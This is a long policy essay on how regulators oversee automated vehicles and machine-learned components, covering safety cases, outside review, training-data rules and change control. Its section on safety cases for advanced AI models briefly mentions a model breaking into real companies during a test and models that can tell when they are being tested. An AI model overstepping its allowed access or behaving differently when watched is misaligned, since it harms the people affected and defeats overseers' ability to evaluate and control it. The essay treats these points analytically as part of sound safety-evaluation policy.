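American car makers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal standards, and no official approves a model before it goes on sale. NHTSA investigates defects afterwards and can require a recall. The standards cover equipment such as brakes and lamps, but none tests how well an automated system drives.

On 15 January 2025, NHTSA proposed adding a voluntary programme, usually called AV STEP, in *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025). Companies that joined would have accepted an independent assessment and extra reporting in return for possible exemptions from the federal standards. Mondaq reports that a car makers' association thought the burden of reporting would outweigh the benefits of membership for most applicants, while the National Safety Council wanted the programme to be mandatory. NHTSA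 withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026 because it expected few companies to take part. By then it had also made ordinary exemptions quicker to obtain, which gave companies even less reason to volunteer.

One of those exemptions went to Zoox, whose robotaxis have no steering wheel or pedals. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes how the agency now supervises such exemptions. The agency first authorises the operations that the cars can already handle, and can change the terms as the technology develops or safety problems appear. This is a sensible way to regulate software that changes, but it applies only to cars that need an exemption. A driverless car with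 an ordinary steering wheel and pedals can meet the old standards, and so need no exemption, even if it drives badly.

NHTSA plans to fill this gap with performance rules. It announced in March 2026 that it would develop tests of driving competence. Sidley's *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) quotes the official plan for "objective, practicable, and repeatable" tests and notes that NHTSA has not yet proposed a rule. In July NHTSA began a three-year, $5 million project with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, part of an engineering standards organisation, to gather data for the tests. Newsquawk's *US NHTSA says it expects to introduce its first federal safety standards* gives the agency's target as January 2029. If the project runs its full three years, it will end about six months after that.

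Because the law requires objective tests, a manufacturer must be able to make sure beforehand that its vehicle will pass. NHTSA may therefore have to disclose its test cases, and companies could then train their systems on them. As a compromise, NHTSA could publish the scoring method and the range of conditions, then draw the actual cases at random on the day of the test. It is unclear whether the courts would accept this.

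The Department of Transportation's national strategy of 3 September 2026 settles none of these questions. It creates no binding duties, according to a second law firm's summary, also on Mondaq (2026). NHTSA remains responsible for vehicle safety, and the states for licensing, registration and traffic law. The strategy's management practices, including safety management systems and control of software updates, will appear in voluntary guidance. The United States also voted in June for a global regulation on automated driving, the counterpart of UN Regulation No. 185, but American companies would not have to follow it until NHTSA wrote its own rule.

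China and Britain both require government approval before automated vehicles can be sold or used. China's mandatory standard for automated driving takes effect on 1 July 2027, and car makers there need official approval for each model. In Britain, under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers must authorise a vehicle before it can legally drive itself. Their draft safety principles of June 2026 measure vehicles against a careful and competent human driver.

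| | United States | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rules require | Equipment standards, with no test of driving competence yet | Compliance with a mandatory national standard from 1 July 2027 | Driving at least as safe as that of a careful and competent person |
| Who checks | The maker certifies, and NHTSA investigates afterwards | The government, before sale | The government, before the vehicle may drive itself |
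| What is still open | The content and date of the competence tests | How well passing the standard predicts safety on the road | The final principles, and what evidence will satisfy them |

The British measure is stricter than a comparison with average drivers, some of whom are drunk or distracted, but it is harder to apply. Police records show how often all drivers crash, but nobody keeps a separate count for the careful and competent ones. Officials could apply the principle to single events by asking what such a driver would have done at a flooded road or a closed lane. For an overall crash rate, they will have to choose a substitute group they can measure, such as drivers with clean records and recent car models.

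### Stages, voluntary starts and postponements

California's rules of April 2026 grant permission in stages. A company must test its vehicles with a safety driver, then without one, before it can deploy them commercially. It must complete a minimum number of test miles before moving to the next stage. The state's 2025 draft set that minimum at 50,000 miles per stage for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks.

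A threshold of 50,000 miles can exclude a very bad system, since one that crashed as often as Autoware.Universe did in its tests would have about 150 crashes over that distance. But it is a poor test for a moderately bad one. Waymo's human benchmark is 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, so a system five times as dangerous as people would still have a 39% chance of finishing without an injury crash. Companies can also collect easy miles on quiet roads. California could make the threshold more informative by also counting encounters with construction zones, emergency scenes and school buses.

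The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, chose to start with a voluntary code for autonomous ships. It planned to adopt the code in May 2026 and then gather experience with it. Work on a mandatory version is due to start in 2028, with adoption by July 2030 and entry into force in January 2032. This gives regulators time to correct the code before it binds anyone. In the meantime, only the most careful shipowners may follow it, which would make it look more effective than it is. Shipowners at least have a reason to practise following the voluntary code, because they know a mandatory one is planned. AV STEP gave car companies no such reason.

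The European Union set fixed dates for some duties in its AI Act, then had to move them because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to run a "continuous iterative process" of risk management, which is a management rule. These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for systems such as hiring software, and a year later for AI built into products that already have safety rules. An amendment moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, and took effect only six days before the first duties were due. Companies lost nothing by waiting, and those that had prepared on time had spent money earlier than they needed to.

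The European Commission first proposed starting the duties once the standards were ready, with the two later dates as a backstop. Lawmakers preferred fixed dates because they are more predictable. The Commission's version would have been better for a duty that companies can't meet without a standard, provided those companies don't control when the standard is finished.

### Expiry dates, review triggers and staggered starts

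A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the regulator renews it. It protects companies from paying indefinitely for a practice that does not work, which was the main danger of acting early in the worked decision above. Without sunset clauses, obsolete rules accumulate. NHTSA's *Removing Obsolete Directives From Phase-In Reporting Requirements* (2026), for example, is a full federal rule written to delete leftover reporting duties. Sunset clauses fail when the regulator renews rules without looking at the evidence, or when a useful rule lapses because the study evaluating it is late or the legislature is deadlocked. Companies may also put off spending as the date approaches, hoping the rule will lapse. The regulator can reduce these problems by making renewal depend on a published study and allowing one short extension if the study is late.

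A review trigger reopens a rule when something measurable happens, such as a certain number of incidents. It can respond faster than a fixed date, but companies may try to keep the count down by reporting fewer incidents or classifying them differently. Chance can also set off a review. If a company averages two incidents a quarter and five or more trigger a review, chance alone will trigger one in about 5% of quarters. With ten such companies, the regulator should expect about two false alarms a year. The trigger should therefore start an inquiry rather than impose an automatic penalty.

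Staggered start dates apply a rule to some companies, products or places before others. They let regulators fix mistakes while the rule affects few companies, and the later group can serve as a comparison. Staggering fails if companies stay just below a size threshold or rush products out before the start date to escape the rule. Regulators often exempt older vehicles from new standards because adding hardware to them is expensive. That reason doesn't apply to driving software, since a company can update its old and new cars on the same day.

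Shared software also makes it difficult to compare cities. If a rule applies to Waymo in Phoenix but not in Austin, and Waymo improves its software in response, the cars in Austin will improve too. A regulator can therefore compare cities only to judge local measures, such as training with fire crews, and has to compare releases or companies to judge software.

### A sample timetable

This timetable applies the combined rule on emergency vehicles. A "delay" means that a driverless car holds up an emergency vehicle or crew for more than ten seconds.

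| Month | What applies | Trigger for the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every company reports its miles, its encounters with emergency vehicles and its delays | Two full quarters of reports, which match fire department records in at least 90% of sampled cases |
| 6 | Every company analyses the hazard. In half the cities, chosen by lot, it also carries out a local plan with the emergency services | 50 delays in the remaining cities, or month 24 if that comes first |
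| 12 | The regulator tests each company's current release in 300 encounters and publishes the results, with no penalty for failing | Two laboratories agree on at least 95% of the encounters |
| 18 | A company must pass the test before it adds cars or cities | Five or more delays in a quarter where the regulator expected two, which starts a review of that company |
| 27 | The regulator publishes its comparison of the cities | Delays at least a third lower in the cities with local plans, which extends the plans to every city |
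| 36 | The whole rule expires unless the regulator renews it | Renewal requires the published comparison and test results |

If the trigger for a step is not met, the regulator should postpone only the duties that depend on that step. For example, disagreement between the laboratories is a reason to delay the compulsory test due in month 18, but not the local plans.

The figure of 50 delays comes from the size of effect the regulator wants to detect. If the local plans halve delays, the comparison will show a reduction of at least a third about 91% of the time, compared with about 4% if the plans do nothing. These chances assume that the two groups of cities have equal numbers of emergency encounters and that delays happen independently. A power cut could cause dozens of delays at once, so the regulator should count each such event as a single delay and study it separately.

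If the cities have fewer than 50 delays by month 24, the regulator would know that delays are uncommon, but not whether the local plans helped. It could keep the plans in cities that already have them if fire crews find them cheap and useful, and let the requirement expire everywhere else.

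## Safety management, safety cases and outside review

A management rule depends on how well a company deals with its own hazards and whether outsiders can tell. Regulators usually ask for a safety management system and a safety case. A safety management system is the company's standing arrangements for finding hazards, deciding what to do about them and following up as part of its daily work. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that one product is safe enough for a stated use in a given set of conditions.

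### From a report to a closed action

Safety management systems are well established in aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, divides them into safety policy, risk management, assurance (checking that the controls work) and promotion (training and communication). Risk management is the part that handles individual hazards. Suppose a remote worker at a driverless taxi company has to reverse a car out of a flooded underpass:

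1. The worker reports it, even though nobody was hurt. The company does not punish honest mistakes that such reports reveal, because otherwise people would stop filing them.
2. A safety analyst enters the hazard in a log, gives it an owner and a deadline, and searches the fleet's records for similar events.
3. A manager with the authority to restrict service closes underpasses to the fleet for the time being.
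4. Engineers find out why the car entered the water, and estimate how often this could happen and how bad it could be.
5. A named executive chooses a remedy, or accepts the risk in writing and gives reasons.
6. Engineers make the change and test it, including for any new hazard it creates.
7. The company watches the fleet through several heavy storms. If the cars stay out of the water, the owner closes the action and updates the hazard list and the safety case.

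An action should stay open after step 6, when the update goes out, until there is evidence from the field that the update worked. A year after Waymo sent out its school bus correction, NHTSA was still asking whether it had worked. An inspector can therefore learn a lot from how many actions in the log the company closed without such evidence and how many it had to reopen. The inspector should also check that somebody holds the authority needed at step 3. Carlucci and colleagues found nobody with that authority in the published plans of AI developers.

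### A small safety case

Suppose the same company wants to put release 12 of its driving software into service. Its top claim is that, while release 12 is in use, the cars will illegally pass fewer than two in every 1,000 stopped school buses they meet. Three claims support it:

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The software recognises a stopped school bus | 3,000 recorded encounters, none of them used in training, with no misses |
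| Once the software has recognised the bus, the car waits until the stop arm is in | 3,000 simulated encounters with no early starts, and a sample repeated on a test track with the same result |
| If illegal passes become more common, the company will notice and restrict the fleet within a day | Records of two unannounced drills |

A car can pass a bus illegally because it misses the bus or because it moves off too early. By the rule of three, each failure happens in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters, with 95% confidence. Both bounds hold with at least 90% confidence, so together the failures stay below two in 1,000. The drills support the words "while release 12 is in use", because bus designs and routes may change after the tests.

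Now a reviewer notices that the simulated encounters used release 11. Release 12 changed how the software predicts other road users' behaviour, and a similar change caused Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses in 2025. The safety case therefore no longer has evidence that the car waits, although release 12 may still be safe. Neither of the other claims can make up for the missing evidence, so the top claim fails. The company can rerun the simulations and track tests on release 12, or keep its cars away from school bus routes until it has done so.

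Safety engineers call an objection like this a defeater. A good safety case lists the defeaters its authors thought of and explains how they answered each one.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The two texts have largely the same technical content but differ in legal effect, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places where an authority approves each vehicle model before sale, such as the European Union, Japan and South Korea, and it binds the countries that apply it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides how much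 of it to write into national law. A country that decides it cannot use the template is expected to tell the UN why, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* put the rules' entry into force about a month away. But the United Nations' formal notice of the Regulation (2026) is dated 30 July, and governments have six months to object, which fits the January 2027 date in The Straits Times. Official guidance on how to apply both texts will be adopted in March 2027 at the earliest, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules.

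Both texts require an automated driving system to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". The Japan News' *U.N. Plans to Set Safety Regulation Standards on Automated Driving* (2026) points out that the draft set no strict numerical goals. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told governments in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on fixed tests with pass marks (GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) carries the minutes). An assessor therefore spends most of the time judging the manufacturer's own work. Under the Regulation, the assessor is the national approval authority or a technical service acting for it. The grounds for refusal in this table follow from what the manufacturer has to show:

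| Part of the rules | What the assessor examines | Grounds for refusing approval |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management | The manufacturer's policy, responsibilities, hazard procedures, training and communication, over the system's whole life | The audit finds a missing process, or one that does not cover this product |
| Safety case | Claims, arguments and evidence for the whole driving task, including what the system does when something fails | A claim has no adequate evidence, or the case omits foreseeable conditions |
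| Simulation | The scope and limits of each set of simulation tools, and the evidence that its results are credible | The manufacturer relies on a simulator for conditions it cannot reproduce |
| Track and road tests | The manufacturer's results, and tests that the assessor chooses to confirm them | The results contradict the safety case, or the manufacturer has not dealt with the system's part in a test collision |
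| Monitoring in service | Arrangements for detecting serious events and trends and reporting them | The manufacturer could not detect or report what the rules require |

Several of these entries rest on late changes and draft guidance. A June amendment to the template, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), added the duty to document the limits of each simulator. It also clarifies that the detailed provisions on track tests apply only when an assessor conducts or requires such tests, so some systems might be approved without a track test.

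The draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lets assessors derive confirmatory tests from the claims in the safety case, run them in simulation, and choose conditions inside the operating domain, at its edge or outside it. Testing outside the domain is valuable because a manufacturer's own scenarios omit the hazards it has overlooked. For example, an assessor could put a car that is supposed to avoid floods in front of a burst water main. Assessors would judge whether the manufacturer's tests cover enough by considering the surroundings, driving skills, scenario types and traffic rules together, since none of these is sufficient alone. After any collision in testing, the manufacturer would have to find the root cause and, if the system contributed, show before approval that it had dealt with the problem. Test laboratories would not need formal accreditation.

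Manufacturers must keep monitoring their vehicles after approval, and each vehicle must carry a data recorder. The draft template called for prompt notice of critical events, short-term reports on serious ones and periodic reports on trends. Manufacturers can also track warning signs that come before crashes. In October 2026 the European Commission presented a test of two such measures on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a large study of drivers. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883 (GlobalAutoRegs (2026)). Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, this measure would rank the crash as riskier about 88% of the time. The study covered human drivers, so researchers still have to check whether the same warning signs work for driverless cars.

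UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, also centres on a safety case. It contains long lists of prompts, for which engineers must explain how they dealt with each hazard or why it does not apply, and it requires independent assessment. UL 4600 is voluntary and does not set a minimum level of driving performance. Its prompts would usefully supplement the UN rules, which leave manufacturers to find more of the hazards themselves.

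### Weak points in the UN rules

Manufacturers choose their own measure for comparing an autonomous system with a careful driver. Draft guidance from July 2026 asks them to explain how they interpret this comparison and apply it in each country. Two companies could choose different interpretations and both win approval. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, told NHTSA that the comparison needs objective criteria to be enforceable.

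The guidance on "unreasonable risk" is no more precise. SAE, the engineering standards body, proposed that a fault found in service should count as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity shows that it presents an unreasonable risk. This test is circular, and a manufacturer and a regulator who disagreed about whether to withdraw a car could both cite it.

Another danger is that audits will check whether documents exist and not whether people use them. One July proposal would delete the expectation that a company actively develop its staff's competence through structured training, and have assessors check that training plans exist and are maintained. Another would remove the word "effective" from a reference to communication channels and refer only to their existence. A company could meet both without anyone following the plans or using the channels. A better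 proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have the company evaluate its management system to make sure it remains effective. Assessors should ask to see the results of that evaluation.

Britain pointed out in a September paper that some requirements have no matching assessment and some assessment provisions correspond to no requirement. Other subjects, including remote assistance and systems that use a single AI model for the whole driving task, are waiting for a second phase of work, with draft amendments due by January 2029. An assessor applying the first version could examine how a taxi responds to an unlit traffic signal without examining how many remote workers the company employs, which mattered in the San Francisco power cut. Japan has asked the drafting group to consider whether single-model systems need their own requirements, because investigators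 may be unable to reproduce a failure or find its cause.

About 60 countries take part in the mutual recognition arrangement behind the Regulation, so a car approved in one can be sold in others without further tests. This saves a lot of repeated work. It also lets a manufacturer choose where to apply, and drivers wherever the car is sold depend on how good the approving country's assessors are.

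In *A Laboratory on the Road* (2026), the legal scholar Magnus Eriksson makes a broader criticism of the EU's own 2022 rules for driverless vehicles, which take a similar approach. Eriksson argues that approval never resolves the uncertainty about how a system will behave, and that monitoring after release makes the public subjects of an endless experiment. That description is accurate, but no feasible amount of testing would resolve the uncertainty before release, so a regulator can only choose how large the experiment is and how quickly it can be stopped. The UN rules do more to detect problems than to limit the number of cars while there is little evidence.

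### Do safety cases reduce harm?

The best-known safety case regime began after the 1988 disaster on Piper Alpha, a British oil platform in the North Sea. On 6 July the night shift started a pump without knowing that its safety valve had been removed for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended in 1990 that the operator of every platform submit a safety case to the regulator, and the requirement became law in 1993.

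British waters have not had a comparable platform disaster since, but that is weak evidence for safety cases. If such disasters happened once every 25 years on average, there would still be about a one in four chance of going 33 years without one. Smaller events are better evidence, and recorded leaks of oil and gas did fall. However, Britain began to record leaks systematically only in late 1992, so there is no good baseline from before the change. The industry also got a new regulator, new rules on fire and explosion, and better isolation valves in the same period, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the safety cases.

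The Nimrod crash shows how badly a safety case can fail. In September 2006 a British military patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case, completed the year before, should have identified the danger of fuel reaching a hot air duct. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and had treated the case as a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems, which prepared the safety case, left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without reading BAE's reports.

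Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have the people who operate the equipment write them. He suggested calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the equipment was safe. One crash cannot show how often safety cases fail, but this one shows that a completed case is not evidence that somebody looked for the hazards.

Research has not settled whether safety cases work. Much of it studies assurance cases, a wider category that also covers properties such as security. For *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), a study for NASA, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill reviewed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners. The study lists seven claimed benefits, with the evidence for and against each. For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), Cheng and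 colleagues interviewed nine practitioners and safety experts. The interviewees found the cases helpful for communicating about safety across specialities but complained of poor tools and a shortage of experienced people.

These are studies of opinion. People who write safety cases for a living can judge whether the work helped them think, but they can't know how many accidents it prevented, and those who found it useless may have moved to other jobs. A study of outcomes would compare accidents, leaks or missed defects with and without a safety case. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, complained in 2011 that most papers on safety cases explained how to prepare one or gave the author's opinion, without evidence that the method worked.

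Patrick Graydon, a researcher at NASA, has called for claims about the benefits of safety cases that are specific enough to test. "Safety cases improve safety" is too vague, partly because people use the term "safety case" for very different documents. A testable claim might be that reviewers who receive a safety case find more deliberately planted defects in a day than reviewers who receive the same evidence without the argument. That experiment would take weeks and would not require waiting for accidents. Until researchers have run a number of such experiments, regulators should require safety cases because they are fairly cheap and give outsiders a specific argument to challenge, but should not accept a finished case as proof that a system is safe.

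### What a reviewer should look for

People who write a safety case are trying to show that a system is safe, so they tend to look for evidence that it is. Leveson considers this confirmation bias the method's main danger, and would have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. A reviewer can ask which test results would have made the company delay the release. If nobody can name one, the company had probably made its decision before the tests. It also helps if a separate team writes the strongest possible case against the system and the company submits both documents.

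Vague claims are easier to spot. No test result could disprove a claim that the software "adequately handles" school buses, so no evidence can support it either. The reviewer should ask for a number, a place and a software version, and then work out what the number means in service. The top claim in the worked case is precise, but if the fleet meets 500 stopped school buses a day, it still allows up to one illegal pass a day. A regulator may well find that too many. To lower the limit to one in 10,000 encounters, the company would need about 60,000 successful trials for each of the first two claims, with no failures.

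Safety evidence will often be out of date for any product whose software changes several times a year. The simplest check is to list the release used in each test beside the release the company wants to deploy. Where they differ, the company has to explain why the older result still applies. The reviewer should also look for changes outside the software, such as a new city or a smaller team of remote workers.

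Faulty reasoning can survive expert review. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues examined three real safety arguments, two about European airspace and one about a nuclear waste store, and found fallacies in them (*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, 2006). Some of the arguments drew conclusions from irrelevant evidence or treated a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

A reviewer whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, and there is unusually good outcome data on this problem. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a randomised trial run with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, India. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a randomly selected group, the regulator assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund,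 and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. The incentive to be lenient is a bigger worry for safety cases, because judging one is harder than measuring smoke and an auditor's leniency is harder to detect. The same three measures would be cheap to copy.

The American system does not yet provide for such review. Consumer Reports warned NHTSA that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" if the manufacturer alone decides its system is safe enough. NHTSA's planned voluntary guidance may include a chapter on safety cases, and the agency will take comments until at least July 2027.

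### Safety cases for advanced AI models

Researchers have proposed safety cases for the most capable AI models too. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, describe four kinds of argument that a developer could make:

- The model is not capable of causing a catastrophe.
- It may be capable, but safeguards such as monitoring and restricted access would stop it.
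- It could get past the safeguards, but it reliably behaves as its developers intend.
- AI advisers that have earned people's trust judge it to be safe.

The easiest safety claim to test is that a model lacks the ability to cause serious harm. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues sketched an argument of this kind for cyberattacks in *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI* (2024). The developer lists the ways in which a model could help to cause serious harm, designs tasks that stand in for the difficult steps, and shows that the model fails at them. Such arguments become harder to make as models improve, and they are much weaker for a model that has already broken into real companies during a test. The developer then has to rely on safeguards, or on the model's good behaviour, which is hard to establish if the model can tell when it is being tested.

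Safety cases for AI models also lack agreed requirements. A car manufacturer can start from traffic law, a stated operating domain and the vague standard of a careful driver. No authority has set an acceptable probability of catastrophe for a general-purpose model, or decided which harms count and how strong the safeguards must be. The developer therefore writes both the requirements and the argument that they have been met. A competent reviewer could find every step of the argument sound and still have no basis for calling the model safe enough.

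A regulator could begin with narrower requirements that do not depend on agreement about catastrophe. For example, it could require a developer to show that an agent cannot delete live data without a person's approval, or that staff can stop all copies of a model within ten minutes. Engineers know how to argue for and test claims like these.

### Access and skill

Outside reviewers need to test the exact version the company intends to release, on scenarios they choose, and not just read a summary of the company's results. They should also be able to search the raw test records, since a company can overlook an incident in its own files, as Anthropic did. They need the hazard log, including its open entries, the history of changes, and private conversations with the engineers and remote workers who know which procedures people skip. For an AI model, they also need a copy without the safeguards,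 to tell whether the model is unable to do something or only refuses to do it.

When one company supplies the driving system and another builds the vehicle, the reviewer needs access to both. Britain and its vehicle approval agency have examined whether authorities could approve such a system separately from the vehicle. They listed withheld information and unclear legal responsibility among the difficulties. A regulator can address withheld information by making approval conditional on the supplier's cooperation, with confidentiality terms that bind the reviewer but let it report every finding to the regulator.

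No one person is likely to have all the skills needed for a safety review. A team reviewing a driverless car needs someone who understands machine learning, a statistician, a road safety specialist, someone who knows how people work with automated systems, and an experienced auditor. Such people are scarce, and software companies can usually pay them more than a regulator can.

If a full review takes a team of five people two months, each team can complete six a year. A regulator overseeing ten companies, each with four major releases a year, would then need seven teams, or 35 people. It could manage with fewer if it reviewed each company's whole safety case once and then only the parts that each new release affects. But the reviewers would depend on the company to identify those parts, which is hard when the change is a retrained network.

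## Rules for training data, testing and later changes

A reviewer cannot tell what has changed in a retrained network by reading it. Rules for learned components therefore cover the work around the network, such as how engineers choose the data, what they test, and which tests they repeat after an update. The most detailed rules are in aviation, where the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls this work learning assurance. It includes everything a developer does to be confident enough that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the component performs as well as required.

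### Aviation's six steps

Engineers traditionally draw a development project as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through tests at each level. *CoDANN II* (2021), a joint report by EASA and the Swiss avionics company Daedalean, describes a W-shaped version for machine learning. The extra strokes in the middle cover preparing the data, training the model and checking both before the model goes on an aircraft. The steps below follow the order of EASA's guidance, and a regulator in any industry could make the demands in the second column.

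| Step | What a regulator could demand | Failure it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| State the operating domain | A list of conditions with their ranges, and of uses the system is not for | Someone uses the component in conditions nobody designed it for |
| Derive data requirements | A table of how many examples each condition needs | The data omit a rare but dangerous condition |
| Check the data | Independent relabelling of a random sample, and a search for test images that also appear in the training set | Labels are wrong, or the test repeats what the network has already seen |
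| Train | A record of the data version, settings and every training run | The company picks one lucky run that it cannot reproduce |
| Verify the trained model | Results on unseen data, separately for each condition | A good average hides a weak condition |
| Verify it again on the target hardware | The same tests, with timing, on the computer that will fly or drive | Compression or slow processing changes what the system does |

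EASA separates the whole system's operating domain from the learned component's. The component's domain needs finer detail because engineers use it to decide what data to collect. Suppose a car's stated domain is city streets by day. For the network that recognises stopped school buses, engineers would also have to list bus models, kinds of daylight, distances and directions of approach. Five bus models, four kinds of daylight, three distances and three directions make 180 combinations. At 50 images each, the network needs 9,000 images, and a regulator can ask which combinations have no images.

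EASA sets objectives for this work but does not specify how to meet them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method and applies it to a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. The method produced a more detailed list of conditions than others had defined for the same use. The added detail should help engineers choose data, but it is not evidence that the resulting network is safer.

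EASA's two-year MLEAP research project studied how to check that data are complete and representative. Complete data include every condition in the domain, while representative data include them in roughly the proportions the system will meet. The two aims conflict for rare events. If one street scene in 10,000 contains a stopped school bus, a representative set of 100,000 scenes has only about ten. Engineers have to add more of these scenes for training and keep a separate set with realistic proportions to estimate performance in service.

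Separate results for each condition matter because an average can hide poor performance in one of them. If a tenth of the test scenes are at dusk and the rest are in full daylight, a network that is right 92% of the time at dusk and 99.8% of the time in daylight scores about 99% overall.

The final step is necessary because the model on the aircraft is often a compressed copy of the one engineers trained. ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system, uses precalculated tables to advise pilots, but these tables are hard to fit on certified aircraft computers. A neural network can store them in less space but loses some of the information, so researchers have proposed combining the network with a safety net that keeps the results correct. Engineers can check this network against the full tables. There is no such table of right answers for a pedestrian detector, so tests on the target hardware can show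 only that the installed copy behaves like the original.

AI tools now do some development work, such as labelling images or writing tests. EASA (2026) suggests that a tool may not need approval if someone independently checks all of its output. If people rely on unchecked output for safety-related work, the tool should meet a standard that matches the risk.

### Drafts with a narrow scope

None of this is binding yet. EASA published its proposal on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, it still described the document as a proposal. Its general specifications respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to each branch of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial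 Intelligence for Aviation is now open*.

The main industry standard is late. EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation equipment, and SAE have been working on it since 2019, as ED-324 and ARP6983 respectively. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), an August presentation, reports that the drafting committee was working through about 1,800 comments and hoped to publish in June 2026. The working group's web page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

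The 2025 draft covers only models that engineers train on labelled examples before use and then freeze. It leaves out security and human factors, and developers cannot use it for anything above level C on aviation's scale of safety importance. Levels A and B are for functions whose failure could kill people. A driverless car's braking decisions can also kill people, so a road regulator who copied these steps would be using them for more dangerous functions than aviation's committee allows.

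No study links any of the six steps to fewer accidents. Aviation could hardly have produced one because, as Werner and colleagues point out, it still has no certification process for AI-based systems. Some steps are easier to justify without such a study. An engineer can show that test images duplicate training images, or that a compressed model gives different outputs from the original, so a regulator can require those checks because of the errors they catch. It is much less clear how much a longer description of the operating domain improves safety.

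### Road vehicles and the York method

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies similar steps to cars. It builds on two existing standards, one for electronic faults and one for dangers that arise without a fault. Developers treat a dataset much as they would a part, with its own requirements, design, checks and maintenance, and analyse how errors in the data could make the car unsafe. It has no equivalent of the level C limit. It also lets developers choose their own measures and pass marks, so two companies could both follow it while accepting very different rates of missed pedestrians.

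AMLAS, a free method that researchers at the University of York published in 2021, is easier for an outside reviewer to use because each of its six stages produces part of a written safety argument. Developers first turn a requirement for the whole vehicle into one for the network. For example, "stop for pedestrians at crossings" becomes a distance at which the network must detect them and an accuracy it must reach. Developers then train the network on one set of data and test it on another as they work. A separate team uses a third set, which the developers never see, for the final verification.

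A regulator should require that third set and have an independent laboratory hold it, because developers can train a network to pass tests they have seen. AMLAS is voluntary and was designed mainly for models that do not learn in service. No study compares accident rates with and without AMLAS or ISO/PAS 8800.

### Approving changes in advance

All three approaches mostly cover getting a model into service. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone further than most regulators in setting rules for later changes. A manufacturer that significantly changes an authorised medical device normally has to apply again, which is slow for software that could improve with each new batch of data. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device, and the agency issued its final guidance for AI devices two years later.

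A plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, the procedure for making and testing each one, and the benefits and risks. The following example, with invented numbers, is for a program that flags strokes on brain scans:

1. The manufacturer may retrain the model to work with two more makes of scanner.
2. The plan states where the new scans will come from, who will label them and how engineers will retrain the model.
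3. On 1,000 unseen stroke scans from each new make, the new version must find at least 92% of the strokes. It must also do no worse than the current version on the old makes, and raise no more false alarms.
4. The manufacturer sends the update to a few hospitals first, tells users what has changed, and goes back to the old version if it misses more strokes.
5. Using the program for children or for a second disease is outside the plan and needs a new application.

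If the new version finds only 91% of the strokes, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. It also cannot lower the pass mark on its own, because the FDA authorised that too. Setting the pass mark in advance is the plan's main strength, since companies find it easy to call a result good enough once they have seen it.

The weakness of such a plan is that it covers only foreseen changes, with tests chosen to check their intended effects. A plan for Waymo might have allowed engineers to improve the prediction of other road users, and required them to test only whether the predictions became more accurate. The August 2025 release could have passed that test and still sent cars past stopped school buses. A plan should therefore include a fixed set of safety tests that every release must pass, whatever its purpose. No study has shown that medical devices with these plans injure fewer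 patients.

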